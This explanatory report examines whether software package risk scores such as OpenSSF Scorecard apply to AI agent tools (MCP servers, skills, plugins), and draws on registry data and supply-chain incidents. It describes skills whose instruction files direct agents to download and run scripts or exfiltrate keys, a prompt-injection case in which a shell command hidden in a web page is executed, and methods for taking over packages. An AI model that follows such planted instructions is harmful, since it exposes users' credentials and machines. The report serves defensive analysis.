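# Using software package risk metrics to rate the tools and plugins that AI agents install

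## Packages, agent tools and what a risk rating is for

A package is reusable code that a developer publishes to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, so that other people can install it with a single command. Most modern software relies heavily on packages, and the developers who install them have usually never met the people who wrote them. Over the past decade, researchers and security companies have developed indicators for judging a package from the outside, such as who maintains it, how often new versions are released and how many other packages it depends on.

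AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software, now install third-party components, or agent tools. An MCP server offers functions to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. A plugin bundles skills, MCP servers or commands for one agent product. The registries for these tools are young, and it is not obvious how much of what people learned about rating packages still applies. The answer depends largely on what happens during installation.

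### How a package gets onto a machine

When a developer types `npm install weather-client`, the package manager looks up the name in the registry and gets a list of published versions. It picks one, usually the newest that the project's settings allow. Then it reads that version's list of dependencies and repeats the procedure for each of them, and for their dependencies, until nothing is missing. The components added this way are called transitive dependencies, and installing one package can add hundreds of them.

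Up to this point the package manager has only moved files around. A stranger's code first runs at the next step, if any package in the tree, even one five levels down, has an install script. npm has traditionally run these scripts automatically, with the privileges of whoever typed the install command. On PyPI, a prebuilt package runs nothing during installation, while a source package runs its own build code. Without an install script, a package's code first runs when the developer's program imports it. A check meant to prevent harm therefore has to finish before the install scripts start, which is earlier than many people imagine.

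### How a skill or an MCP server gets there

Installing a skill is simpler, because it only requires copying a folder to where the harness looks for skills. The harness is the software around the model that runs its commands and decides which need approval. The directory skills.sh, for example, gives a one-line command for this that takes the name of a GitHub repository. *Harness Engineering* (Mitra et al., 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine have some form of skills system. In one of the nine, Pi, the harness gives the model an index of available skills, and the model opens the full SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool.

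*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill's instructions become commands. The harness does not run a bundled installer automatically. Instead, the model reads SKILL.md each time the skill is used and fills in a command template from it. The harness then runs the command with the user's privileges and feeds the output back to the model. If SKILL.md recommends downloading a script from the web and running it, the agent may do so. A scan of the 48,682 skills in the ClawHub registry in March 2026 found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky install instructions in SKILL.md files as in the installers. A reviewer who checked only install scripts, as is the habit with packages, would therefore miss most of these instructions.

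A local MCP server is much closer to a package, and usually is one. The user or the agent adds an entry to a configuration file. An example in SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* consists of the command `uvx` and the argument `mcp-server-fetch`. The harness runs that command, which carries out the whole package installation described above and then starts the server. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the harness gets the list of tools from the server, adds it to the tools the model can choose from, and turns the model's choice into a call. So installing a local server brings in code, and here too the model receives descriptions written by the publisher.

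The configuration entry for a remote MCP server is a web address, and nothing is installed on the user's disk. The code stays on the publisher's machine, where the publisher can change it at any time and nobody else can read it. The user's agent receives tool descriptions from the server and sends it the user's data, often with a credential. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted 1,000 remote servers without credentials in November 2026, and 275 rejected them for lack of authentication.

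Plugins can combine all of these. The social media plugin on ClawHub's *RADAAR* page takes three commands and an API key to set up, and it gives the agent 94 tools. All of them forward requests to the company's own MCP server, so even a careful audit of the plugin's local code would miss most of what the user now depends on.

A hostile package on a developer's laptop can already read the credentials stored there. With an agent, text can also put those credentials to use. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill adds no privileges to the session but gives the skill authority to direct the agent.

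### The registries, and what they check

The official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers in mid-July 2026 and 24,135 in late August, and Wang and colleagues found 49,562 records by 24 October. The registry holds no code, only metadata that points to a package or a web address. Publishers must prove control of a GitHub account or a domain, which determines the first part of the server's name. The registry leaves code scanning to npm, PyPI and similar package registries, and to the marketplaces that reuse its data, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. Its maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and "completely broken servers", according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*. They must define that last category narrowly, because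 when Afsar launched 400 randomly chosen npm-based servers once each, without credentials or repairs, 150 failed to complete even the opening exchange.

Many more servers exist outside this registry, though how many depends on what counts as one. For November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (2026) counted 332,130 servers reachable only over the network, 151,497 available only as packages to run locally, and 21,129 available both ways. It used broad criteria, such as including any npm or PyPI package with "mcp" in its name, and found a working list of tools on only 98,542 servers.

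ClawHub is the skill and plugin registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 skills there in June and 68,096 in July. In the registry's early months, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented skills that sent users' cryptocurrency keys out over Telegram. ClawHub brought in the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in response.

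Accounts of how ClawHub currently reviews skills conflict. OpenClaw says that before any skill is published, three scanners send their results to an AI reviewer, which rates the skill Clean, Suspicious or Malicious. Pandey and colleagues found no mandatory pre-publication review in ClawHub's documentation. OpenClaw's scan data partly resolves the conflict. Of the 67,453 public skill versions it covers, 25,504 are rated Suspicious, so that rating does not keep a skill out of ClawHub.

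The web-hosting company Vercel runs skills.sh, a directory that covered more than 60,000 skills in early 2026. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says that the installer displays reports from three security companies before adding a skill. Skills that the audits flag as malicious disappear from search and the leaderboard, but a user with the direct link can still proceed after seeing a warning.

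According to Pandey and colleagues, SkillsMP promises automated scanning at install time in its documentation. They also cite crawls that found 73,193 skills in January 2026 on one of the two marketplaces they studied. This must be SkillsMP, since ClawHub had far fewer skills in March, and the figure is surely out of date. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, put the total of publicly available skills at 1.43 million, nine times the number three months earlier, though the number of distinct skills is lower because people often copy and rename them.

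Vendors also run catalogues, such as GitHub's MCP registry, from which developers can add a server with one click. Researchers have mostly measured the open registries, so most of the evidence about agent tools comes from them.

### Vulnerable or malicious, likely or costly

An agent tool can be vulnerable, meaning it has an unintended flaw that others can exploit, or malicious, meaning it was made to do harm. Li and colleagues give the example of a vulnerable travel skill that instructs the agent to fill in a city name from whatever it is reading. If an attacker hides a shell command in the destination field of a web page, the agent passes it along and the user's machine executes it. VirusTotal (2026) analysed 314 malicious skills from the ClawHub account hightower6eu, whose publisher presented them as legitimate tools and used them to deliver malware.

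The distinction matters for ratings because a signal can predict one risk and not the other, or even point in opposite directions for the two. For example, a three-year-old release has had plenty of time to collect CVEs, the publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, but people have also had three years to notice if it was stealing passwords. A release from this morning has had little time for either. A rating that treats age simply as good or bad will therefore be wrong about one of the two risks.

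Scanners show a similar split. ClawHub's reviewer judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them, while SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and overbroad capabilities, had flagged 14. Yet SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the skills with a Suspicious verdict. (The reviewer sees both scanners' output before deciding, so neither figure is an independent test of accuracy.)

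A rating also has to keep the likelihood of harm apart from its size. In the simplest case the expected loss is the product of the two,

expected loss = p × L,

where p is the probability that the tool does harm and L is what the harm would cost. Say a skill has a one percent chance of being hostile. In a throwaway test environment the worst outcome might cost $100, for an expected loss of one dollar. In a session that holds the keys to a company's cloud account it might cost a million, for an expected loss of $10,000. These numbers are made up, but the skill is the same in both cases. A registry can estimate p. It cannot know L, because much of L depends on what the user has left within the agent's reach.

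Pandey and colleagues measured something like the two quantities separately on 6,309 listings from ClawHub and SkillsMP. They gave each listing a verdict on intent and a score for exposure, meaning how much damage its capabilities would allow. Only 338 listings, or 5.4%, got a verdict of suspicious or malicious, while 1,621 had high or critical exposure. Of those 1,621, 1,306 had a benign verdict, so a review that checks only for hostile intent would pass about four in five of the listings that could do the most damage. The benign verdicts seem mostly right, since the team read 140 benign listings in full and found no missed threat. However, language models produced the verdicts, and repeat scans reproduced them only 84% of the time. The sample also leaves out the most and least popular skills, so 5.4% is not a rate for either marketplace as a whole.

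### Signals, scores and gates

A risk signal is one observable fact about a component, such as its age or its number of maintainers, that people take as evidence of risk. A risk score combines several signals into a number or a grade. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, offers a simple one for MCP servers. A scanner looks for eight classes of weakness, each with a weight w of 5, 3 or 1 for high, medium or low severity, and a server's score is

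S = Σ w_c × [the server has at least one finding of class c].

A server that is open to the network without authentication (5 points) and has a dependency not pinned to an exact version (1 point) scores 6. The score is the same whether it has one unpinned dependency or thirty.

A server's risk score is less reliable than it looks. Kraishan checked 42 findings from each of seven classes by hand. The scanner was right about unpinned dependencies 93% of the time, but only 17% of the time about command injection, where outside input can end up running as a command. Yet command injection adds five points to the score, while an unpinned dependency adds one. Kraishan corrects the overall prevalence figures for these errors, but not the scores of individual servers.

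Risk signals and scores can't stop an installation without an install gate, an automatic check that can halt it before any code runs. For a skill, the gate should act even earlier, before the folder reaches the place where the model will read it. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small working gate at the firm Workloft. It is a script that runs SkillSpector on a skill and refuses the skill if there is any high or critical finding. The script blocked nine of ten malicious skills that Alfred and Bob had planted. Their scan of 107 real skills, plugins and configuration sets also produced 276 findings at those levels, of which none was malicious and 269 were plain false positives. With so many false alarms, a team that enforced such a gate without exceptions would probably switch it off within a week.

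All this suggests that a package signal transfers to agent tools if it meets three conditions. First, the data have to exist. In Afsar's August census, 12,004 of the 24,135 servers in the official registry were remote-only, with no package and so no dependency list or install script to examine. Second, the signal still has to predict harm, and one that did so on npm may be a poor predictor on a registry that roughly doubled in size between late August and late October. Third, a person or program has to check the signal before installation. Human developers often skip that step, and an agent that installs a tool halfway through a task may never open the page where the signal appears.

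## How package risk scores are calculated and what they predict

The best-known package risk score comes from Scorecard, a program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. Scorecard examines a project's source repository, usually on GitHub, and rates how carefully the maintainers work. The reasoning is that a team that reviews changes and restricts who can alter the main branch will ship fewer flaws and make it harder for an attacker to insert malicious code. OpenSSF runs Scorecard every week on the million open-source projects it considers most critical and publishes the results, so a developer or an install gate can often look up a score without running the program.

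### Eighteen checks

Scorecard runs 18 checks by default and scores each from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. Each check's risk level determines how much it counts.

| Risk level | Weight | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | Dangerous-Workflow |
| High | 7.5 | Binary-Artifacts, Branch-Protection, Code-Review, Dependency-Update-Tool, Maintained, Signed-Releases, Token-Permissions, Vulnerabilities |
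| Medium | 5 | Fuzzing, Packaging, Pinned-Dependencies, SAST, Security-Policy |
| Low | 2.5 | CI-Tests, CII-Best-Practices, Contributors, License |

A nineteenth check, Webhooks, is experimental. Only Vulnerabilities deals directly with known flaws, by looking up the project and its dependencies in OSV, a database of published vulnerabilities. Most of the others concern development practices. Dangerous-Workflow, for example, searches the project's workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically, for patterns that could let an outsider run code with the project's privileges. SAST checks whether the project uses tools that look for bugs by analysing source code, and Fuzzing checks for tools that do so by feeding the program random input.

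OpenSSF's documentation gives a scoring rule for each check. Code-Review covers roughly the last 30 commits. A project loses seven points if one human change went in without review, and all ten if several did. Approval by an AI reviewer doesn't count, because it gives no confidence that a second person understands the code. Security-Policy awards six of its ten points for a SECURITY.md file with a valid email or web address. Signed-Releases awards eight points if every release comes with a signature file, but it does not verify the signatures.

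Rules like these are easy to apply to a million repositories, but several checks detect the use of particular GitHub features. *the mismeasure of open source* (2026) gives the example of a project that runs its own test servers, reviews patches on a mailing list and has twenty years of careful security work behind it, yet scores worse than a weekend repository that someone started from a template with the default settings on. OpenSSF acknowledges the general problem and warns in its documentation for many of the checks that a low score does not prove a project is at risk.

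### From checks to a single number

Some checks have nothing to examine. A project that has never published a release on GitHub, for instance, cannot have signed one. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, explain that a zero would penalise the project in such a case, so Scorecard records −1 for "inconclusive" and leaves the check out. The total is a weighted average of the remaining checks,

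score = Σ (w_i × s_i) / Σ w_i,

where s_i is the result of check i and w_i is its weight.

Suppose the imaginary package `weather-client` has these results on six checks:

| Check | Weight | Result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Maintained | 7.5 | 10 | 75 |
| Vulnerabilities | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Security-Policy | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| License | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
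| Signed-Releases | 7.5 | inconclusive | left out |
| Total | 32.5 | | 250 |

The score is 250 / 32.5, or 7.7, even though the package has so many known, unfixed vulnerabilities that it got zero on the Vulnerabilities check. With more checks, that zero has little effect on the score. The weights of all 18 checks add up to 105, so a package that gets zero on Vulnerabilities and is perfect on everything else scores 975 / 105, or 9.3. An install gate that accepts anything above 7 would accept both packages.

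In May 2026, OpenSSF (2026) gave a real agent tool, the MCP server of the AWS Powertools project, a total score of 7.8 even though it scored zero on Code-Review. The zero was based on a single unapproved change, so it is weak evidence about the team's habits. A user who sees only the 7.8 doesn't know that the check failed or how little evidence the failure was based on. OpenSSF cautions that users can't learn from the total what a repository is or isn't doing, and newer versions of Scorecard let them test for a specific behaviour instead.

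Scorecard leaves inconclusive checks out of a package's score, so two packages that both score 7 may have few checks in common. If `weather-client` had received a zero for Signed-Releases instead of an inconclusive result, its score would have dropped from 7.7 to 6.25. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) analyzed Scorecard results for 146,951 npm repositories. Signed-Releases was inconclusive for 97.7% of them. Dangerous-Workflow, which has the largest weight, was inconclusive for 73.2%, mostly because the repositories had no workflows to examine. Earlier versions of Scorecard gave repositories without workflows a 10 on this check. The weekly scan also omits CI-Tests, Contributors and Dependency-Update-Tool because they would take too many requests to GitHub, so a published score can differ from one that a user calculates.

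### Criticality, and a newer index

OpenSSF's *criticality score* is easy to confuse with Scorecard, but it estimates how important a project is, from 0 for the least critical to 1 for the most. Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* writes out the formula, which comes from the programmer Rob Pike:

C = (1 / Σ α_i) × Σ [α_i × log(1 + S_i) / log(1 + max(S_i, T_i))].

S_i is the value of a signal, α_i is its weight, and T_i is a threshold above which a higher value earns nothing more. Of the ten signals, the number of contributors and the number of dependents have a weight of 2 each. The project's age, the number of organisations involved, commit frequency and comments per issue each have a weight of 1. Recent releases and two counts of issue activity get 0.5 each, and the time since the last update gets −1. Because of the logarithms, the first few contributors or dependents add more to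 the score than later ones. With a threshold of 5,000 contributors, a project with 70 earns half the credit available for that signal. Kubernetes, the widely used system for running software across many machines, scores 0.99.

A high criticality score is a reason to look at a project more closely, because many people would be harmed if something went wrong. The score is a very rough proxy for L, the size of the loss, summed over everyone who relies on the project. It contains almost no information about p, the probability of harm. A project that nobody has touched for years counts as less critical, but it also gets a worse result on Scorecard, the other OpenSSF score.

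Importance is also hard to measure from public data. The "dependents" signal counts how often commit messages mention the project, and OpenSSF (2022) notes that such counts cannot include proprietary dependents. An earlier attempt, a 2015 census of important open-source software, gave the little-noticed compression tool xz-utils 6 points out of 13, which put it on row 254 of the list, according to *the mismeasure of open source*. In 2024, xz-utils turned out to contain a backdoor that could have exposed a large number of Linux servers. The importance of agent tools would probably be even harder to measure, because people add skills and MCP servers to their own configuration files, which leaves no trace in any public repository.

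The Dependency Confidence Index, which Albrecht and Reitmann presented in *DCI* in August 2026, is a newer score that tries to cover more than Scorecard. It combines nine factors into a number between 0 and 1. They asked ten software developers to compare the factors in pairs, and derived weights that add up to 1. Security has the largest weight at 0.277, followed by source code quality at 0.164 and project health at 0.140, while reputation has the smallest at 0.037. Twelve automated measurements supply the values of the factors. Reputation, for example, is the number of GitHub stars divided by 3,800.

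Albrecht and Reitmann then tried the index on the PyPI packages with the most dependents, and managed to score 92 of them. All 92 had perfect results on both security measurements, so security, the factor developers considered most important, added 0.277 to every score and had no effect on the ranking. Dependency management had a weight of only 0.096 but the most influence (a correlation of 0.76 with the final score), because it was a yes-or-no measurement and the packages differed on it. The tool also failed to measure test coverage and recorded a zero for every package, an error that Scorecard's −1 is meant to prevent.

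The pair tested the index's validity by comparing it with Scorecard on the 85 packages that had both scores. The correlation was 0.396, or 0.228 after they removed the measurements that the two scores share. This agreement is moderate at best, and it doesn't show that the index measures risk unless Scorecard does too.

### Do packages with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities?

In 2022, Zahan and colleagues tested whether Scorecard results predict reported vulnerabilities. They took results for 958,547 npm and PyPI packages and looked the packages up in two vulnerability databases. They analyzed only the 2,422 packages that had a reported vulnerability. They first trained four models to predict the number of vulnerabilities from the individual Scorecard checks. The best model explained 12% of the variation, and the worst did slightly worse than always guessing the average.

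In a fifth model, which used the total score, each additional Scorecard point was associated with an average of 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, the reverse of what the team expected. But the total score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerabilities, so it is nearly useless for judging a single package.

Zahan and colleagues suggest that popular projects may have more reported vulnerabilities because people examine them more closely. The packages they studied averaged 427 direct dependents and 72 million downloads over twelve months, but the team did not control for popularity and so couldn't test the idea. *the mismeasure of open source* makes the same argument about OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, which have hundreds of CVEs because security researchers look at them constantly. An obscure file parser may have no CVEs only because no researcher has looked at it for more than a decade,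 and that neglect makes it the bigger danger. Zahan and colleagues also cite OpenMRS, a medical records system that had 11 reported CVEs when researchers using five detection techniques found 1,047 vulnerabilities in it. With gaps that large, differences in reported counts may depend more on how hard people searched than on how many flaws there were.

The study has two other weaknesses. Several checks cover only the last 90 days or the last 30 or so commits, while a reported vulnerability may be many years old. A project that tightened its procedures after a bad year would therefore have both a high score and a long list of reported vulnerabilities. The sample also contained only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so the study cannot show whether high-scoring packages are more likely to have none, which is what somebody choosing a package would most like to know.

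Zahan and Williams repeated the analysis on the 146,951 npm repositories and fixed much of this. They included projects without vulnerabilities, controlled for age, size, contributors, downloads and number of dependencies, and compared high-scoring projects with similar low-scoring ones. This time, projects with higher scores had fewer vulnerabilities and updated outdated dependencies sooner.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different things. Scorecard's own check had found no unfixed vulnerabilities in the 2022 sample, so that study counted flaws that had already been found and fixed. The later study counted flaws that were still open in the project or its dependencies. A popular, diligently maintained project can easily have many fixed flaws and few open ones. Open vulnerabilities matter far more to someone about to install the current version,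 and Scorecard does reasonably well on that measure.

Code-Review, Maintained, Pinned-Dependencies and Branch-Protection had the strongest associations, but each could be positive for one outcome and negative for another. High-scoring projects also seemed to replace vulnerable dependencies faster, though the comparison of similar projects suggested that this had more to do with the kind of project than with its security practices. Higher scores go with fewer open flaws on average, but even a weak association will show up clearly across nearly 147,000 repositories, so a project that scores 7 may not be noticeably safer than one that scores 6.

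A much smaller study, *AgOSS* (Dudhaiya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), found no such association. It covered 66 open-source projects used in agriculture, from farm record-keeping platforms to the software on field sensors. The researchers could list the dependencies of 55 projects, and 36 of these had at least one dependency with a known vulnerability. Scorecard's rank correlation was 0.23 with the number of vulnerabilities, 0.10 with the number per dependency, and −0.04 with the number that attackers are known to have exploited. None of these differs reliably from zero. However, Scorecard's correlation with the number of contributors was 0.69.

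Dudhaiya and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Maintainers control their own review rules and branch settings, but most vulnerabilities come from the packages they build on, so a disciplined team with hundreds of dependencies can inherit more than a careless team with three. With only 55 projects, however, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to almost 0.5, so the study cannot establish that scores and inherited vulnerabilities are unrelated. It does make it unlikely that projects with high scores have far fewer inherited vulnerabilities, at least before adjusting for project size. A rating should therefore assess dependencies separately rather than rely on the Scorecard total to cover them.

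All three studies are about vulnerable packages, and none tests whether a low score predicts that a package is malicious. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since anyone can add a licence and a security policy within minutes. Zahan and colleagues also mention a 2022 warning from the security company Checkmarx that attackers can forge the dates and authors of commits to make a new repository look old and appear to have respected contributors. Branch protection and code review probably do help when an attacker steals a contributor's account in an honest project, but they don't stop a publisher who intends harm from the start, such as the ClawHub account behind the 314 malicious skills.

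### What Scorecard can see of an agent tool

Scorecard works best on a local MCP server with its own GitHub repository, like the AWS one. Even then, given an npm package's name, it uses the name only to find the source repository and does not examine the package the user installs. If an attacker steals the publisher's npm password and uploads a malicious release, the score stays the same. Many packages have no score at all. Zahan and Williams began with 2.1 million npm packages and had to discard 41% because they could not connect them to a GitHub repository.

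Scorecard rates a repository as a whole, but a single repository can hold hundreds of skills, each in its own folder. If a stranger contributes a malicious skill to a well-run collection, that skill gets the same score as the rest of the collection. The problem exists on npm too, where Zahan and Williams excluded about 91,000 of 264,000 packages because they shared a repository with another package. Excluding shared repositories doesn't help a user who wants one particular skill from a large collection.

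The bigger gap is that none of the 18 checks considers what an instruction file, SKILL.md, tells an agent to do. A repository could contain only a licence, a well-written security policy and a SKILL.md that tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger. If its owner made a small edit twice a week for six months, by OpenSSF's rules it should get full marks for Binary-Artifacts, Vulnerabilities, Maintained, License and Security-Policy. Six checks, including Dangerous-Workflow, would be inconclusive because there are no workflows, releases or pull requests to examine. Even if the other seven scored zero, the overall score would be 300 / 67.5, or 4.4. The median for the farm-specific projects in *AgOSS*, which are presumably not malicious, was 3.3.

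For a remote MCP server, Scorecard can at most rate a repository that the publisher says contains the code. It can't check whether the server runs that code or what happens to the data that agents send there. Many remote servers have no public repository, and the only accurate rating for those is "unknown". A zero would treat a careful company with closed source code like a negligent one, and if a rating tool left the server out, users might mistake the missing rating for approval.

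No published study seems to have run Scorecard across a large set of MCP servers, let alone skills, so nobody knows how the scores are distributed there or whether they predict anything. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) rates 222 repositories of MCP servers, but it uses its own score. The closest evidence comes from Kraishan, who tested which visible characteristics of MCP servers predict security weaknesses. How recently a server had been updated and what licence it had, which both resemble Scorecard checks, were weak predictors or none at all, and popularity was no better. The strongest predictors were the server's age and the size of its code. Scorecard rates neither, except that its Maintained check sets a minimum age of 90 days. Kraishan identified weaknesses with a scanner that was wrong about most of its command-injection findings, and these errors may have hidden some real relationships. Still,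 the results give little reason to expect that a high Scorecard total would identify the safer MCP servers.

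## Publisher history, popularity and upkeep

Scorecard can't detect a stolen registry account, but other package signals cover the publisher's account, how many people use a package, or how recently somebody worked on it. Registries and GitHub publish most of this information, and users and marketplaces rely on it because reading the code takes far longer.

### Six weak links in npm

In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021), Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues examined which npm packages an attacker could most easily take over or abuse. They downloaded the metadata of 1.63 million packages in June 2021 and proposed six signals of this risk, based on past attacks and conversations with security specialists at GitHub.

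| Signal | Why it might matter | What the team found on npm |
|---|---|---|
| Expired maintainer domain | Whoever buys the domain can receive the maintainer's password-reset emails | 2,818 domains for sale, whose maintainers own 8,494 packages |
| Install script | It runs automatically during installation | 2.2% of packages have one |
| Unmaintained package | Nobody fixes flaws or notices a takeover | 58.7% of packages had not changed in two years |
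| Too many maintainers | Every account is another target | 1.7 per package on average, 32.4 in the top 1% |
| Too many contributors | Maintainers can't review everything properly | 40 contributors per maintainer in the most extreme 1% |
| Overloaded maintainer | One person has too many packages to look after | The 1% with the widest reach own 180 packages each on average |

The attack behind the first signal begins when a maintainer's email domain expires, for example because a small company closed and stopped paying for it. An attacker buys the domain, sets up email there and asks npm to reset the maintainer's password. This works unless the account has two-factor authentication or uses a different address. To find such domains, the team ran 93,000 domains through a registrar's bulk search, which listed 5,346 as available. The search was wrong about 33 of the 50 they rechecked, so they checked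 all 5,346 by hand. The exposed packages were mostly obscure, with an average of 2.43 direct dependents. But 33 of the 14,892 most popular packages also had a maintainer with an expired domain, and those 33 averaged 11.1 million downloads a year.

Install scripts are the only signal that the team compared systematically with known attacks. Of 3,635 packages that npm had identified as malicious, 93.9% had an install script, compared with 2.2% of packages overall. An install script multiplies the odds that a package is malicious by about 43, but malicious packages are rare. If one package in 1,000 were malicious (an invented figure), only about 4% of packages with install scripts would be malicious. If a gate blocked every package with an install script, about 96% of the packages it blocked would be harmless.

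Looking at what the script does helps much more. The team searched the install scripts for terms such as `curl` and `/etc/passwd`, which left 74 packages, 11 of them malicious. All 11 sent data about the user to an outside address. Three months later, npm's list of malicious packages included ten of them, and the team reported the other. For skills, the same search has to cover SKILL.md too.

The study includes no comparable test of the other five signals. Three of them have no natural threshold, so the team looked at the most extreme 1% of packages or maintainers, a cutoff that would select some in any registry, whether or not they were risky. The unmaintained signal is too broad, since it applies to more than half of npm packages.

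The team also surveyed 470 npm developers. More than half agreed that expired domains, install scripts and unmaintained packages are weak links. Fewer than 20% agreed about the three signals that count maintainers, contributors or packages per maintainer, and over 40% disagreed. One respondent called having many contributors "a desired state of open source". The respondents came from the tenth of maintainers who own the most packages, so many of them were judging whether they themselves were a risk. Still, their suggestions seem better than the signals they rejected. Several wanted a warning when a package changes hands or gains a new maintainer. Unlike a count of maintainers, such a warning would have revealed the handover of event-stream, a popular package whose owner had lost interest in it and gave it to a stranger who turned out to be an attacker.

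### The node-ipc compromise

Five years after the study, an attacker probably used an expired domain to get into node-ipc, a widely used npm package that lets programs exchange messages. On 14 May 2026, three malicious versions appeared within 55 seconds. They belonged to different release lines, so that projects on old versions would pick one up too. The code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser data, and sent them out hidden in requests for internet addresses.

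Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, traced the malicious releases to an account called atiertant, one of the package's twelve maintainers. Before then, the account had published nothing since April 2022 and had never released a version of node-ipc. Its email address used the domain of a software company that seems to have closed. On 10 March 2026, 65 days before the malicious releases, somebody registered that domain again and set it up to receive email.

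Carta calls an email takeover a working hypothesis. Nobody outside npm can see whether the password was reset, and a stolen login session or an infected computer would also explain the releases. Carta's company has an interest in this explanation because it sells a monitoring product that had flagged the account 15 days before the attack. But the domain's registration date and the account's publishing history are public, and they fit the hypothesis well.

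The signals from 2021 would have given mixed results. A search for domains on sale would have found this one only until 10 March. After that, a check would have had to detect that the domain was newer than the account using it. The package didn't count as unmaintained, since its last legitimate release was 21 months old and the study's limit was two years. It had twelve maintainers, which is a lot for npm but well below the average of 32.4 in the top 1%. An account that had been inactive for four years released a package it had never released before, which was the clearest warning and more specific than any of these signals. npm records who publishes each version, so an install gate could check for this.

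Agent tools have the same weakness, and in some cases it is more severe. The official MCP registry accepts control of a domain as proof of a publisher's identity, so a stranger who buys a lapsed domain could presumably publish under the old name. If a remote MCP server's own domain lapses, an attacker may not need a registry account, because whoever buys the domain can receive the requests that users' agents keep sending, including any credentials in them.

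### What trusted publishing and provenance add

A stolen account is less useful to an attacker if the account alone can't publish. Under trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, a maintainer specifies which GitHub repository and workflow file may release the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for permission to publish that expires within minutes. Larson of the Python Software Foundation explains that maintainers then no longer have to share long-lived, often powerful credentials with outside systems, where an attacker could steal them.

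The procedure also produces provenance, verifiable evidence of the source code and build process a release came from. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with oidc is generally available* (2025), every package published this way includes provenance by default. In the node-ipc case, the attacker uploaded the files directly, without changing the GitHub repository. A gate that required provenance from node-ipc's own repository would have rejected all three versions.

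Provenance is reliable only if the link between a package and its repository is secure. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes a flaw that the company Bloom Security found in npm's version of this link. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, which stays the same if the owner renames or transfers it. The identity token contained this number, but npm checked only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become free. An attacker could then create a repository under that name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish a new version of the maintainer's package. The release would have valid provenance, because the attacker's repository had the same name as the one the maintainer had approved.

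Bloom tested the attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if the repository had never published a version of the package, because npm recorded the permanent number at the first successful release. The typical victim would have been a maintainer who set up trusted publishing, never used it and later moved the repository.

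Bloom reported the flaw in June 2026. Since October, a new trusted publishing setup expires after 48 hours unless a release has gone through. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before then.

Other attackers got valid provenance without this flaw. In a compromise of TanStack's packages, attackers inserted code into the project's real release workflow, took the identity token from the machine's memory, and published 84 malicious packages with provenance pointing to the correct repository. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard these records follow, states that provenance did not protect users in this case. In June, an attacker used a compromised maintainer account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches of Red Hat repositories. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* counts more than 30 packages released with a credential-stealing worm and valid provenance.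 Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another such package in September.

Provenance shows where a release was built, so an attacker who controls that place gets valid provenance too. A publisher who means harm from the start can also provide accurate provenance for malicious code. For a rating, provenance is most useful when it is missing or differs from that of earlier releases. If a package's last twenty releases came from one repository and today's came from a laptop, a gate should probably hold the new release until someone has reviewed it.

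Few agent tools have a history of this kind to compare with. A local MCP server on npm can have provenance like any other package, but Kraishan notes that signing and provenance are largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. People usually share skills by copying folders, and Jia and colleagues cite a complaint from Claude Code users that the record of a skill's original repository, path and version number is lost once somebody submits a copy elsewhere. In Kraishan's data, 2,548 servers in the official MCP registry pointed to a repository that no longer resolved. A stranger may be able to claim some of the names in those links, and a rating tool that followed the link would then assess the stranger's code.

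### Names and track records on skill registries

A publisher's history helps only if the user can tell which publisher a tool comes from. This is fairly easy on npm, because each package name belongs to one package. But of the 1.43 million skills that Jia and colleagues analyzed, 58.73% share their name with at least one other skill. Someone who reads a good review of a skill and then searches for it by name may well install a different one.

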